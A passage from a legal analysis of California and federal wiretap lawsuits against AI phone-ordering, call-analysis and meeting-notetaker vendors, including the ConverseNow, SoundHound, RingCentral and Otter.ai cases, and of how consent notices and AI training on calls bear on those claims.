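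It is less clear how this fits the California Supreme Court's test in *Flanagan*. The test is whether a person could reasonably expect that nobody was overhearing or recording, not whether the subject was sensitive. A card number is relevant because people tend to be careful about where they read one out, but it is not decisive, because people also give card numbers to companies that have just told them they record their calls.

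If a call is confidential only when the caller gives sensitive information, some of ConverseNow's callers may have no claim under Section 632. For example, someone who ordered a pizza for collection and paid cash at the counter might have given only a first name. Such differences could make it harder for a judge to approve one class of all callers. Illston did not need to consider that yet, and she limited her ruling on confidentiality to "the pleading stage".

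### The settlement and the dispute over who pays

ConverseNow has since agreed to settle a proposed class action over its voice agent, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (June 2026). The description matches *Taylor*, although MLex's summary does not name the case or give the terms. The settlement does not establish that ConverseNow broke the law, and the questions of who redirected the calls and what ConverseNow did with them are now unlikely to reach trial in that case.

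Taylor sued only ConverseNow, but an earlier plaintiff had sued Domino's as well. In October 2024 Daniel Padilla sued both companies in federal court in Michigan, alleging that ConverseNow used recordings of customers' calls to train its AI. He sued on behalf of California residents, according to National Law Review's *PIZZA PRIVACY PROBLEM*. Padilla dropped the suit on 29 January 2025, the day before Taylor filed hers, as Bloomberg Law's *Consumer Drops Domino’s Suit Over Use of Phone Calls to Train AI* (2025) reports. He dropped it without prejudice, so he kept the right to sue again.

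Suing only the vendor makes a case simpler because the plaintiff does not have to prove that the restaurant aided the vendor. The restaurant may still face legal costs. Lexology's *Domino’s Pizza seeks indemnity* reports that Domino's has accused ConverseNow of refusing to honour an indemnity agreement (a promise to cover another company's legal losses) after the vendor's AI exposed the chain to privacy class actions. The dispute involves Illinois's voiceprint law as well as CIPA.

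Saladrigas and colleagues advise businesses to check the indemnity terms in their contracts with AI vendors because of this kind of risk. An indemnity protects a business only as far as the vendor is willing and able to pay. A vendor that serves many restaurants with the same software could face claims over all of them at once.

### The call to Chipotle

In late July 2026, a Californian named Thompson sued a larger defendant, SoundHound, in Alameda County Superior Court over its "Smart Ordering" phone agent. SoundHound says more than 25 restaurant brands use its products across more than 10,000 locations, according to *SoundHound AI*, a partner page from the restaurant ordering software company Olo.

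Thompson alleges that SoundHound's voice agent answered when she called a Chipotle restaurant. As Bleicher and Landis describe the complaint, the software transcribed the conversation as she spoke and collected her name and credit card information. SoundHound allegedly kept the information to improve its AI models and shared call data with outside contractors and processors. She brings claims under Sections 631, 632 and 632.7 of CIPA and California's Unfair Competition Law, and for the common-law tort of intrusion upon seclusion, an offensive invasion of someone's private affairs.

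Thompson also alleges in her complaint, according to Saladrigas and colleagues, that SoundHound rather than the restaurant answers such calls, before any human greeting plays. This helps her show that SoundHound processed her words in real time. It also lets SoundHound argue, as ConverseNow did, that it was a party to the call because it answered. Illston rejected that argument, but a state judge does not have to follow her.

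SoundHound has a further defence that ConverseNow lacked, because Thompson heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", while the greeting Taylor described included no such notice.

### Is a recording notice enough?

Thompson argues that the notice did not tell her that a separate AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. In her view, consent to one use does not cover every other use. For example, a patient who lets a doctor photograph her for her medical file has not agreed to let the photograph appear in an advertisement.

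SoundHound can argue that callers who hear a recording notice and keep talking have accepted the main intrusion, a permanent copy of what they say. Hardly anyone asks who made the recording equipment or who stores the files. If every notice had to list every supplier that handles a call, callers would sit through a long message and probably ignore most of it. CIPA requires the consent of all parties but does not specify how much detail a notice must give.

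The notice helps SoundHound more under some sections than others, and it is a weak defence to the Section 631 claim. Section 631 forbids reading a communication in transit, and a company can record a call without reading or analysing it. Telling callers that they are being recorded therefore does not clearly tell them that another company's software will interpret their words as they speak.

The notice is a much bigger problem for Thompson under Section 632, which does not protect a call that the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record. A caller who has just heard that the call "will be recorded" can hardly expect otherwise, and the exclusion does not specify who must do the recording. Thompson could reply that she still expected no outside company to be listening, but the exclusion covers calls that may be "overheard or recorded", so expecting either appears to be enough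 to defeat the claim.

Some judges have been more receptive to plaintiffs who object to analysis as well as recording. AT&T subscribers who sued Invoca alleged that it had searched calls for phrases, analysed the conversations with AI and detected callers' sentiment. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the judge found these undisclosed activities by a third party sufficient to plead eavesdropping, in line with two other federal trial courts in California. The ruling supports the idea that analysing a call can be a separate intrusion from recording it. Thompson would still have to explain why her call was confidential if she knew someone was recording it.

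Plaintiffs are making the same argument about other notices. According to Fisher Phillips' *AI Call Monitoring Lawsuits Are Heating Up*, Judy Galanter, who sued the vendor Cresta, admits she heard that her call might be "monitored or recorded for quality purposes". She says nobody told her that a third party's AI system would receive it for purposes unrelated to quality. *Dialpad Class Action Lawsuit Claims AI Tech Company Illegally ‘Taps’ T-Mobile Customer Service Calls* describes a similar suit. The complaint acknowledges that callers are told T-Mobile may record them, but objects that they aren't told about Dialpad.

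The wording of the notices could matter. Galanter's notice gave a purpose, so she can argue that developing an AI product falls outside it. The words quoted from Thompson's notice give no purpose. SoundHound may argue that an unqualified notice covers any ordinary use of a recording, while Thompson may argue that a person ordering lunch would assume the recording was for the restaurant's own records. The ruling in *Busby* helps Thompson, because the court did not treat DISH's recording notice as consent to recording by Invoca.

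Companies can say more than this without reading out a contract. According to MLex's summary of Google's motion, the notices that Google relies on in its own case mentioned third-party service providers. In the restaurant trade, kea's *Supplementary Voice Data Privacy Notice* says that callers hear that the business uses automated voice ordering and will collect, store and use certain information about them if they proceed. A cautious vendor would also give its own name and say whether it uses calls to train its models, since Thompson says she did not know either fact.

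Under the rulings so far, a notice that says only that the call is being recorded seems to be a strong defense against a claim that the call was confidential, but a weak one against a claim that an undisclosed company read it in transit. For claims under Section 632.7, the strength of that defense is somewhere in between.

### A claim that does not need a confidential call

Section 632.7 does not require a confidential call, so a person who orders a pizza on a mobile phone can bring a claim even without giving a card number. Taylor did not sue under this section, which is why ConverseNow could rely so heavily on the argument that an order for pizza toppings is not confidential.

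The section also weakens a vendor's defence that it was a party to the call, because the Supreme Court of California held in *Smith v. LoanMe* that the section covers parties as well as outsiders. The court considered this reading the most sensible and more protective of callers' privacy.

As a result, it should not matter under Section 632.7 whether SoundHound was an outsider, an extension of Chipotle or a party in its own right. This greatly helps Thompson, because she can avoid the dispute over the extension and capability tests that takes up much of the litigation under Section 631.

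Thompson still has to deal with consent. Section 632.7 is about recording, so she must persuade the court that by staying on the line she agreed to a recording by Chipotle but not to one by SoundHound. That is harder than her argument about reading the call in transit, because the notice did mention recording.

*LoanMe* gives little guidance on how much notice is enough. When the lender called the plaintiff, Jeremiah Smith, it said nothing about recording but played a beep three seconds into the call. The trial court found that the beep was adequate notice and ruled for the lender. The appeal court upheld the result for a different reason, that the section did not apply to parties to a call. The Supreme Court of California rejected that reading, reversed on that point and sent the case back. A spoken notice is clearer than a beep, but the dispute over the beep was only about whether Smith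 knew of the recording, while Thompson's complaint is about who else received it.

SoundHound might also argue that its software is not a telephone. Troutman Pepper (2021) describes Section 632.7 as covering a call between a cellular or cordless telephone and another telephone, and a call that goes straight to a server may have a phone at only one end. The argument would be awkward for a company that sells phone-answering software, and Thompson could reply that she dialled an ordinary restaurant number. Still, CIPA disputes often depend on old wording like this.

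### Staying in state court

Plaintiffs with complaints like Thompson's often add a claim under the federal Wiretap Act. She left it out, probably to keep the case in state court, as Bleicher and Landis suggest. In federal court she would have had to show a concrete injury, which may be difficult because her card number was never misused.

She probably gave up little in return. Chipotle presumably agreed to let SoundHound take its calls, and that consent would be enough under the federal Act unless the crime-tort exception applied.

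Even without a federal claim, the case could still move to federal court. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, a company can often move a large class action there if more than $5 million is at stake and at least one class member is from a different state than a defendant. At CIPA's rate of $5,000 per violation, just over 1,000 calls would exceed that amount. But SoundHound has its headquarters in California, so a class of only Californians might not meet the second condition.

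If the case stays in state court and one side appeals, a California appeals court could decide whether AI vendors are outside listeners. Its decision could affect other cases because it would carry more authority on state law than the rulings so far, which came from federal trial judges. Such a ruling would take time, and many of these cases settle first.

### The vendor's privacy policy as evidence

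Thompson relies partly on SoundHound's privacy policy to show that the company is a third party with its own purposes. According to Bleicher and Landis, she quotes the statements about improving its services and another that it shares some information with data partners.

The details of such statements can decide a motion to dismiss. In *Cody v. Ring* (2024), the plaintiff alleged that a chat vendor harvested transcripts, but the judge found the allegations too "generalized and vague" to meet the capability test. Taylor did better because she could quote ConverseNow's website and privacy policy.

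SoundHound's published policy for its voice services in other companies' products, last updated in April 2025, contains support for both sides. SoundHound describes itself as a "processor" for most of these products, meaning that it handles people's information according to the instructions of the restaurant or other business. It could cite this as evidence that it is only an extension of Chipotle. SoundHound also says it keeps information only as long as the business's purposes require, then deletes or anonymizes it unless the law requires otherwise.

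But the same policy allows SoundHound to use the information to "refine and improve" its own audio recognition. SoundHound may share recordings with contractors for quality control, although it says that it alters the audio first and that the contractors have a duty of confidentiality. It may also share information with AI vendors that act as its service providers, such as OpenAI. The policy also mentions the car market, and a restaurant does not need its callers' orders to be used to improve speech recognition in cars.

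SoundHound could answer that better recognition also helps Chipotle by reducing wrong orders. That may be true, and a vendor's purposes are hard to separate from its customer's because improvements to a machine-learning product usually benefit every business that uses it. Under the capability test, however, a benefit to Chipotle would not change SoundHound's ability to use the calls for itself. The policy is less conclusive under the extension test, because it describes what SoundHound "may" do and does not show that the company used Thompson's call that way.

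A company would find it difficult to defend itself by saying that its policy disclosed everything, because people who phone a restaurant do not see the vendor's website. Thompson says that she did not know SoundHound was involved, so she had no reason to look for its policy. The policy can therefore help prove what SoundHound does, but not that callers agreed to it. Publishing less would give plaintiffs less to quote, but the public would also know less about what happens to their calls. A clearer notice at the start of the call would address the problem more directly.

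As of early December 2026, neither SoundHound nor Chipotle was reported to have responded to the lawsuit, and no ruling had been reported.

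## RingCentral and the dental clinics: a defence under federal law

Megan Lisota sued over phone calls to her dentist, relying only on the federal Wiretap Act, which Thompson left out of her complaint against SoundHound. Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed Lisota's claim in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* on 13 January 2026. Jenkins held that, on the facts Lisota alleged, RingCentral had used AI to listen to the calls in the ordinary course of its business.

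### The calls to the clinic

Lisota, a patient of Tru Family Dental, phoned one of its clinics several times over two years, gave her name and asked about appointments. The chain leaves its non-clinical work to Heartland Dental, a dental service organisation (DSO), which also takes some calls after hours or when clinic staff are busy. Heartland is affiliated with more than 1,700 practices, according to Busch in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. Heartland had moved the practices it supports onto a single phone system run by RingCentral, an internet telephone company.

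RingCentral's software transcribes calls live, picks out highlights, writes summaries and analyses the speaker's tone for signs of emotion. Heartland allegedly used it to identify and sort callers and to spot missed chances to book an appointment. A Heartland executive had said the AI flags such calls for the company's agents, who typically get back to the patient within ten minutes. Lisota said she did not know RingCentral was listening and had not agreed to it.

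In July 2025 she sued RingCentral for intercepting the calls and Heartland for procuring the interception, which means arranging for someone else to do it. *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*, a report by Becker's, describes the proposed class as every US resident who had made or received a call that RingCentral processed for Heartland or one of its clinics. The federal Act suits such a broad class because it applies in every state. But she brought no state claim, so a single federal defence could end the case.

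### Why Lisota had standing

The defendants first argued that Lisota lacked standing. When an injury is intangible, federal judges ask whether it resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Lisota's lawyers had not clearly said which traditional harm hers resembled, so Jenkins compared her complaint with two old privacy torts.

Jenkins found no resemblance to the public disclosure of private facts, which requires information to reach the public or be practically certain to. She called RingCentral "little more than a ministerial intermediary", like a company that posts letters for another business. Even if RingCentral used the calls to improve its products, it did so internally.

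Intrusion upon seclusion was a much closer match. Secret wiretapping is a classic example of that tort, and Lisota had described RingCentral as an "unannounced listener". Jenkins did not consider whether Lisota would win an intrusion lawsuit, because standing requires only a similar kind of harm. The defendants also objected that Lisota had given too few details about her own calls, but Jenkins thought it reasonable to infer that RingCentral had intercepted every call to the clinic in some form, including hers. The plaintiffs in the Gemini case, by contrast, failed to establish standing.

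### Two readings of the exception

Under the ordinary-course exception, what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business is not an interception. Lisota did not dispute that RingCentral was such a provider, and her complaint compared it to a traditional telephone company. The parties disagreed about what RingCentral's ordinary business included.

Lisota preferred a narrow reading, which a federal judge in California had used in *Matera v. Google* (2016). It requires "some nexus" between the provider's need to intercept and its ability to provide the underlying service. The defendants preferred a broad reading from another Google case in 2013. That reading covers anything a provider does to further its "legitimate business purposes". RingCentral wins easily under the broad reading, since selling call analysis to businesses is legitimate. Jenkins did not choose between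 the two readings, because she concluded that RingCentral also won under the narrow one.

Lisota argued that a dentist and a patient can talk on the phone without AI. Jenkins answered that RingCentral was selling more than phone calls. It advertised an "AI-powered business communications platform", and it could not supply live transcripts and analysis without listening to calls as they happened.

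The evidence for this came from Lisota's own complaint, which quoted RingCentral's advertising at length to show that the company eavesdropped. Quoting ConverseNow had helped Taylor under CIPA, but Lisota's similar quotations established RingCentral's defence under the federal Act. Lisota objected that she did not have to disprove a defence in her complaint, but Jenkins said that courts routinely consider this one when the complaint itself supplies the facts.

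The ordinary-course exception also protected Heartland, because if RingCentral had not intercepted anything in the legal sense, Heartland could not have procured an interception. This defence is stronger than consent in one respect, because the crime-tort exception, which defeats consent where it applies, does not limit it.

### How advertising differs

Lisota relied on cases in which Facebook and Google had lost similar arguments. In *Campbell v. Facebook* (2014), the judge saw no connection between scanning users' private messages for advertising and providing the message service. Judges had rejected the same defence in cases about Google scanning Gmail messages to target advertisements.

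Jenkins distinguished these cases because the companies had used the messages for advertising, a separate business, while RingCentral's listening was part of the product Heartland had bought. Google had argued in *Matera* that advertising paid for Gmail. Jenkins considered funding a service more clearly separate from providing it than maintaining or improving the service would be, because the money could come from anywhere.

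Lisota argued that two purposes, generating more appointments and using patients' calls to refine RingCentral's algorithms, were as separate from telephone service as advertising. Jenkins replied that generating appointments was Heartland's aim and an example of how RingCentral's analysis worked as part of the phone system. Jenkins also held that refining the algorithms was at least "incidental" to the service.

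### Can a vendor widen its own exemption?

The narrow reading is hardly narrower than the broad one if a provider can define its service to include the interception. Suppose a phone company has carried a clinic's calls for years without listening to them, then adds transcription to every line and starts calling itself a conversation platform. Patients notice no difference, but on Jenkins's reasoning the company can now say that listening is essential to its core service.

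The wording of the Act supports Jenkins's approach, since it refers to the ordinary course of the provider's own business. That business can change, and the new service here was more than a label, because Heartland allegedly used the analysis every day to decide which patients to call back. Judges could guard against mere rebranding by asking whether customers want and use the analysis. This test would ignore the wishes of the caller, who is not the customer, but the federal Act usually requires only one party's consent, so a test based on the customer's wishes would be consistent with it.

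Other judges have read the exception more strictly. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2026), people who used Chrome without turning on "Sync" alleged that the browser sent their browsing data to Google anyway. Google replied that it had received the data in the ordinary course of its advertising and analytics business. On 2 June the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the claim. It held that the exception covers an interception only if the interception helps transmit "the communication at issue" or is incidental to transmitting it. The court quoted an earlier ruling, which called the data's importance to Google's advertising business "tangential, at best".

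The court also followed a distinction Judge Lucy Koh drew in 2021 between a user's communication with a website and the website's separate communication with Google. Koh thought the exception would become far too wide if a provider could intercept one communication because doing so helped another.

RingCentral would probably have lost under that approach. The transcript it produces for Heartland is a separate communication from the patient's call to the clinic, and the call would go through without the transcript. Jenkins asked whether listening helped RingCentral provide its service, while the court in *Calhoun* asked whether the interception helped transmit the message. For an AI call tool, this small difference in wording can decide the case.

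It is hard to say which approach is right. The Act's definition does not mention transmission, which favours Jenkins. But companies that carry messages are also best placed to read them, and the Act would forbid little if it exempted whatever they ordinarily do. *Calhoun* does not directly conflict with Jenkins's decision. It concerned data for targeted advertising, so she could distinguish it as she did the older cases, and neither court has to follow the other.

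### Would training count as part of the service?

Jenkins relied on the looser word "incidental", without saying that training models on patients' calls was a core part of RingCentral's service. She also relied on the complaint's statement that RingCentral processed data for purposes that included "improving, and maintaining the Services". She wrote that Lisota had not plausibly alleged any use of the calls for reasons distinct from RingCentral's communication service.

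A vendor can argue that speech recognition improves when it is trained on real speech, so training on calls is ordinary maintenance for a company that sells transcripts. It could add that it had already acquired the call to transcribe it. If it acquired the call lawfully, reusing a stored copy months later is arguably not a new interception.

RingCentral could have transcribed Lisota's calls without training on them. She argued that it used the calls to refine "various, distinct" products for other customers. *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?*, from the newsletter lawsnap, treats such training as a separate business purpose that makes the ordinary-course defence much harder to establish.

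That seems right where a vendor uses calls to build something new. Checking a faulty transcript to fix an error is plainly incidental to providing transcripts. Using a patient's call to develop a product for an unrelated company is more like Google's advertising, because neither the patient nor the clinic needs the vendor to use the call that way. Jenkins's distinction between funding a service and improving it does not settle how to classify this kind of training.

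### The amended complaint

After Jenkins dismissed the case without prejudice, Lisota filed an amended complaint on 3 February. According to Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Answers the Phone*, the new complaint alleged that the AI tools were a separate, optional product and that RingCentral used patients' calls to train its own models as well as to serve its customers. It also added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion.

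The allegation that the AI tools were optional was central to the January ruling. If a clinic can have RingCentral's phone service without the AI, the AI is not necessary for phone service. However, RingCentral could use the same fact to argue that analysing calls was a separate business, because a customer who chooses the AI has bought something that cannot work without listening to calls.

On 24 July Jenkins ruled for the companies again. Lisota had argued that their reading would destroy any "limiting principle". Jenkins answered that "the facts here fall well within the one that plainly exists", as Busch reports. This time she dismissed the case with prejudice, so Lisota cannot file the claim again. Becker's reports that she did so because Lisota had already had a chance to amend. Both trade reports say that Lisota "failed to prove" her case, which is misleading because the companies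 were challenging her complaint and the case never reached trial.

In January, Jenkins pointed out that Lisota's own complaint presented AI as central to RingCentral's product. Lisota later alleged the opposite and still lost, which suggests that other plaintiffs will struggle to avoid the exception through careful drafting, at least before this judge. As of early December 2026, no appeal had been reported.

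No other court appears to have followed or rejected *Lisota* in a case about an AI call tool. Plaintiffs can still use the federal Act against the makers of some AI products. In August a judge in California allowed a federal wiretap claim against the notetaker company Otter to proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The two results may be compatible, because the exception protects only communications providers. RingCentral carries the calls it analyses, whereas a company whose notetaker joins meetings on another company's platform would find it harder to qualify as a provider.

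### Why plaintiffs have reason to prefer state law

A CIPA claim over similar software had survived in *Valencia v. Invoca* two months before Jenkins's first ruling. Farley and Saladrigas expect future suits to cluster in places where plaintiffs can use a state wiretap law like CIPA, because the ordinary-course exception may block federal claims against vendors whose core service depends on AI.

Three defence lawyers writing on LexBlog suggest that the ruling may also help vendors against state claims. That help could be limited in California, where the nearest equivalent to the federal defence is CIPA's telephone-company exemption, which Google used in 2024. An internet phone company such as RingCentral might try to claim the exemption, but a vendor that only supplies software to a restaurant or shop would need another defence.

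Consent is another obstacle to a federal claim. Jenkins noted that if Heartland's staff had answered Lisota's calls, Heartland was a party to them even though she had meant to reach Tru Family Dental. Heartland could then have consented to RingCentral's listening. In *Taylor*, by contrast, Judge Illston gave weight to whom the caller thought she was talking to. Jenkins left the consent question undecided because the complaint did not make clear who had answered, and neither side had addressed whether Heartland could consent on the clinic's behalf. Under CIPA, RingCentral would have needed Lisota's consent too.

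In filings since January, plaintiffs have only partly moved to state law. Bleicher and Landis think Thompson's choice was about standing, and the Granola complaint, filed at about the same time, includes claims under both the federal Act and CIPA. A plaintiff who brings both claims can lose the federal one and still have a case.

The nationwide class that Lisota wanted would be hard to bring under state law, because only twelve states require everyone's consent to a recording, by lawsnap's count. A patient who calls a clinic from one of the other states may have only a federal wiretap claim, which fails under Jenkins's reading when the phone company itself sells the AI that listens to the call.

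## Otter's meeting bot: consent from the host, not from the guests

RingCentral analysed calls on its own phone system. Otter.ai, a transcription company in Mountain View, California, sends a bot into meetings on Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams, usually because one participant has an Otter account and wants a transcript. The others may have no dealings with Otter. People who say Otter recorded them without their consent are suing the company in *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

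The plaintiffs sue under CIPA, which the host's consent alone doesn't satisfy, and under the federal Wiretap Act, where they rely on the crime-tort exception. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss either claim.

### How the bot joins a meeting

Justin Brewer of San Jacinto, California, took part in a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 while another participant was using Otter Notetaker. He had no Otter account. His lawyers, Wilson, Connors, Tipton and colleagues (2025), sued Otter on his behalf that August, taking much of their *Class Action Complaint* from the company's help pages and privacy policy.

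According to the complaint, the bot joins meetings as an extra participant and sends the conversation to Otter as people speak. If the host has no Otter account, the bot asks the host for permission to join and record. If the host has an account and has linked it to Zoom, Meet or Teams, the bot may join without asking the host. It never asks the other participants, and they can't switch it off. Otter can email people about the recording before a meeting, but only if the account holder turns that setting on.

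Suppose a consultant with an Otter account joins a call hosted by a client, who has also invited two suppliers. The bot asks the client for permission. The supplier on a laptop sees an extra name in the participant list, while the one who dialled in by phone sees nothing. Neither supplier gets a link to Otter's privacy policy.

The account holder may not have made much of a decision either. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) describes how one click on a sign-in button can give Otter access to a user's calendar, email and chat. The bot then joins all the user's meetings, even ones the user has declined, and Otter emails notes to the people who attended, prompting them to connect their own accounts. Joining declined meetings could matter under the federal Act, because the person who consents must be a party to the conversation. A user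 who skipped the meeting wasn't a party, so Otter would need consent from someone who attended.

Brewer's account of what he knew is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he felt his privacy was "severely invaded" when he realised that Otter was secretly recording a confidential conversation. In the complaint, he says he didn't know that Otter, "as opposed to the Otter accountholder", would obtain and keep his words or use them to train its models. He doesn't say that he failed to notice the bot. His complaint resembles Thompson's against SoundHound, since both object to who received the conversation and what happened to it afterwards.

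### Who has to ask the guests?

Otter tells account holders in its privacy policy to "make sure you have the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and other third parties before sharing their personal information. The plaintiffs say few participants ever see the policy, and Brewer's lawyers call the instruction an attempt to outsource Otter's legal obligations.

Having the host or account holder get the guests' consent makes some practical sense. The host invited the guests, can speak to them and probably knows why the meeting might be sensitive, while Otter may know nothing about them until they start talking. Google similarly requires businesses to tell callers about outside service providers.

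The arrangement works only if the host asks guests for consent. A guest isn't bound by a contract between Otter and somebody else, and CIPA has no exception for a vendor whose customer promised to obtain consent but didn't. The promise may give Otter a claim against the customer. It might also help Otter argue that it didn't "wilfully" read a conversation without consent, because it believed the customer had obtained permission. That argument would be easier to make if Otter checked that the customer had permission, or sent the email to participants by default.

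A conscientious host might ask, "I'm using Otter to take notes, is that all right?" The host has then asked for consent to a transcript, but not to AI training. Otter discloses the training in its policy: "We train our proprietary artificial intelligence on de-identified audio recordings." It also trains on transcripts, which it says may contain personal information. Otter says it gets explicit permission before its staff or contractors manually review a recording for training, for example when a user rates a transcript and ticks a box, but guests aren't given that box.

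It is harder to tell from the policy how long Otter keeps the conversation. A reader has to combine two passages, as ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out. Otter keeps personal information for as long as its purposes require, and one of those purposes, training, has no obvious end date. ZwillGen advises companies that depend on other people's consent to get it themselves, or to design the product so that nobody can use it without getting consent.

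It seems technically feasible for Otter to have given guests a choice. According to Brewer's complaint, its competitor Read.ai lets any participant stop a recording, including people without an account. His lawyers also treat Otter's lack of a stop button as evidence that the company intended to record people without their consent. That inference is weak, since Otter may have wanted to prevent one guest from ending everyone else's notes.

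### From four lawsuits to one

Brewer's suit was the first of four against Otter in August and September 2025. On 26 August, Jasper and Michael Walker sued under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires notice and a written release before a company collects voiceprints. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reports that they wanted to represent everyone whose voiceprint Otter had collected in Illinois over the previous five years. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* portfolio lists another suit, *Theus*, over secret recording and training.

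The court combined the four cases on 22 October 2025, according to Levine's *Otter.ai Privacy Class Action* (2026). Mealey's' *Judge Joins Cases Against Otter.ai Related To Notetaker App Privacy Concerns* (2025) reports that the judge found the plaintiffs' allegations substantially similar. In their joint complaint, the plaintiffs added allegations that Otter takes screenshots of meetings and uses voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings.

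They also accused Otter of accessing participants' computers without authorisation, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), both written with hackers in mind. The remaining claims included invasion of privacy and conversion, the civil wrong of taking or using someone else's property as one's own.

Otter denies wrongdoing and asked Lee to dismiss the case. She heard argument on 3 August 2026 and ruled ten days later. The fullest account of the order comes from O’Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, a column for wealth management firms. As he describes it, the main results were:

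| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Proceeds |
| CIPA, core wiretapping claim | Proceeds for every California plaintiff |
| BIPA | Proceeds |
| Invasion of privacy | Proceeds only for the plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |
| CFAA and CDAFA | Dismissed |

Lee let the plaintiffs amend most of the claims that she dismissed.

Lee was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, but some accounts make her ruling sound like a verdict. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) says the court found that an AI notetaker "had acted as a third-party eavesdropper" under federal and state law, but Lee made no such finding. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) is more accurate. It says the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter used their conversations for its own commercial purposes, and could therefore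 proceed with their argument that it was an eavesdropper. O'Connell acknowledges that the order is "not a verdict", but says the court held that all-party consent laws apply to Otter's customers. The plaintiffs had not sued any customers, so Lee did not need to decide what those laws require of them.

### Why the wiretap claims survived

Otter first argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had suffered no concrete injury. *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (Miller, 2026) reports that Lee said at the hearing she was "not persuaded". In her order, she identified the injury as the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent, according to MLex. On this view, the plaintiffs don't have to show that anyone leaked or misused a transcript. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Gemini case, the Otter plaintiffs could point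 to particular conversations that the software had allegedly captured.

Otter also denied any unlawful interception. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Lee allowed the claims based on real-time interception to proceed. Otter sells live transcription, which requires processing speech during the meeting. Brewer's original complaint also included a much weaker argument, that Otter must have learned the contents of conversations as they arrived because it later removed identifying details from them. Removing names from a stored file is little evidence of what Otter did while people were talking.

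The main dispute under Section 631 was whether Otter was an outsider to the meeting. Otter said it merely provided a service at the direction of the account holder or host. Lee rejected this at the pleading stage because the plaintiffs had alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its own models and related services. This alleges actual use, so it should satisfy the extension test as well as the capability test. Otter's privacy policy makes that use hard to deny.

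It is harder for Otter than for ConverseNow to argue that it was a party to the conversation. People in a meeting speak to one another while Otter's bot listens, which puts Otter closer to the listener in *Ribas v. Clark*. The bot appears in the list of participants, but Brewer's lawyers argue that Otter can't "manufacture its own status as a party" by entering a conversation without the others' informed agreement. Bleicher and Landis similarly think that whether a vendor takes part in the meeting may not be the key question if it captures what people say in real time.

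### The case for Otter

Suppose a manager has an assistant from an agency sit in on a meeting, write down everything and send the manager the notes. Hardly anyone would call the assistant a wiretapper, because the other people can see the assistant at the table and can object or leave if they mind.

Otter can argue that its bot does the same job just as openly. Unlike the listener in *Ribas*, a bot that joins under its own name is arguably disclosed. Its visibility could also defeat a claim under Section 632, as a recording notice can. MoFo recommends listing a notetaker as a participant as one way to give notice.

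This argument is strong against a guest who notices the bot, understands it and keeps talking. It is weaker against a guest who dialled in by phone, or who was sharing a screen and never looked at the participant list. People also learn less from the bot's name than from an assistant's presence. Someone might take "Otter Notetaker" for a colleague's program, like a word processor, and not realise that another company is keeping a copy.

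The comparison with a human assistant doesn't hold for training. An agency that kept the notes from every meeting its assistants attended, and used them to train assistants for other clients, would have its own interest in the conversation. Otter could reply that human assistants also learn from experience and take their skills to the next employer. A speech recogniser may learn how people pronounce "quarterly" without learning anything about a company's quarterly results.

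How convincing that is depends on what Otter keeps, because a human assistant's memory fades and isn't a recording. Otter says that it removes identifying details from audio before training on it, but Brewer's lawyers complain that it doesn't explain how. They cite a 2024 study in which researchers trained a classifier on hospital notes with the patients' identities removed. The researchers found that a membership inference attack, which tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, was "quite successful". The study shows that removing names may not be enough, but it is only indirect evidence about Otter, whose models process speech and whose method for removing details is unknown. Otter's policy also doesn't claim to remove personal information from the transcripts.

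Even perfect anonymisation would not prevent the alleged interception, because Otter would already have received and transcribed the conversation. The federal claim requires a separate wrong, and anonymisation would help Otter more in disputing that training on the conversation was one.

### Can training be a separate wrong?

The account holder who brought the bot to Brewer's meeting had presumably consented to the recording. That consent would normally be enough under the federal Act, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *Courts Expand ECPA Wiretapping Liability Through Crime-Tort Exception* quotes the Act's exception for intercepting a conversation "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act".

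The plaintiffs say that Otter had such a purpose. According to MoFo's summary, they argue that Otter captured people's conversations to take the data and train its systems for profit, and that this amounted to intrusion upon seclusion and conversion. Brewer's original complaint also relied on the two computer-access laws.

One objection is that this argument is circular. If a secret recording is itself the invasion of privacy that counts as the further wrong, almost any secret recording falls within the exception. One party's consent would then hardly ever protect anyone, even though Congress made it a defence. Courts have therefore required a wrong that is separate from the recording, as in *Caro v. Weintraub*. Barnes & Thornburg says that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Lee, also requires a purpose other than the interception itself.

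A man who records his business partner in order to blackmail him has a purpose separate from the recording, because the blackmail would be wrong even if he had obtained the information lawfully. If he records the partner only to keep an accurate record of what they agreed, the partner may resent it, but the man does nothing wrong beyond the recording itself.

Intrusion upon seclusion does poorly by this standard because the intrusion is largely the listening itself. Conversion is more promising because it concerns what Otter did with the conversation afterwards, but it depends on treating the conversation as property. Brewer claimed to own his "personal conversational data" and aspects of his voice, yet he still has everything he had before Otter copied what he said. A court would have to accept that copying a conversation can be a wrongful taking, which is a considerable step from taking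 a physical object.

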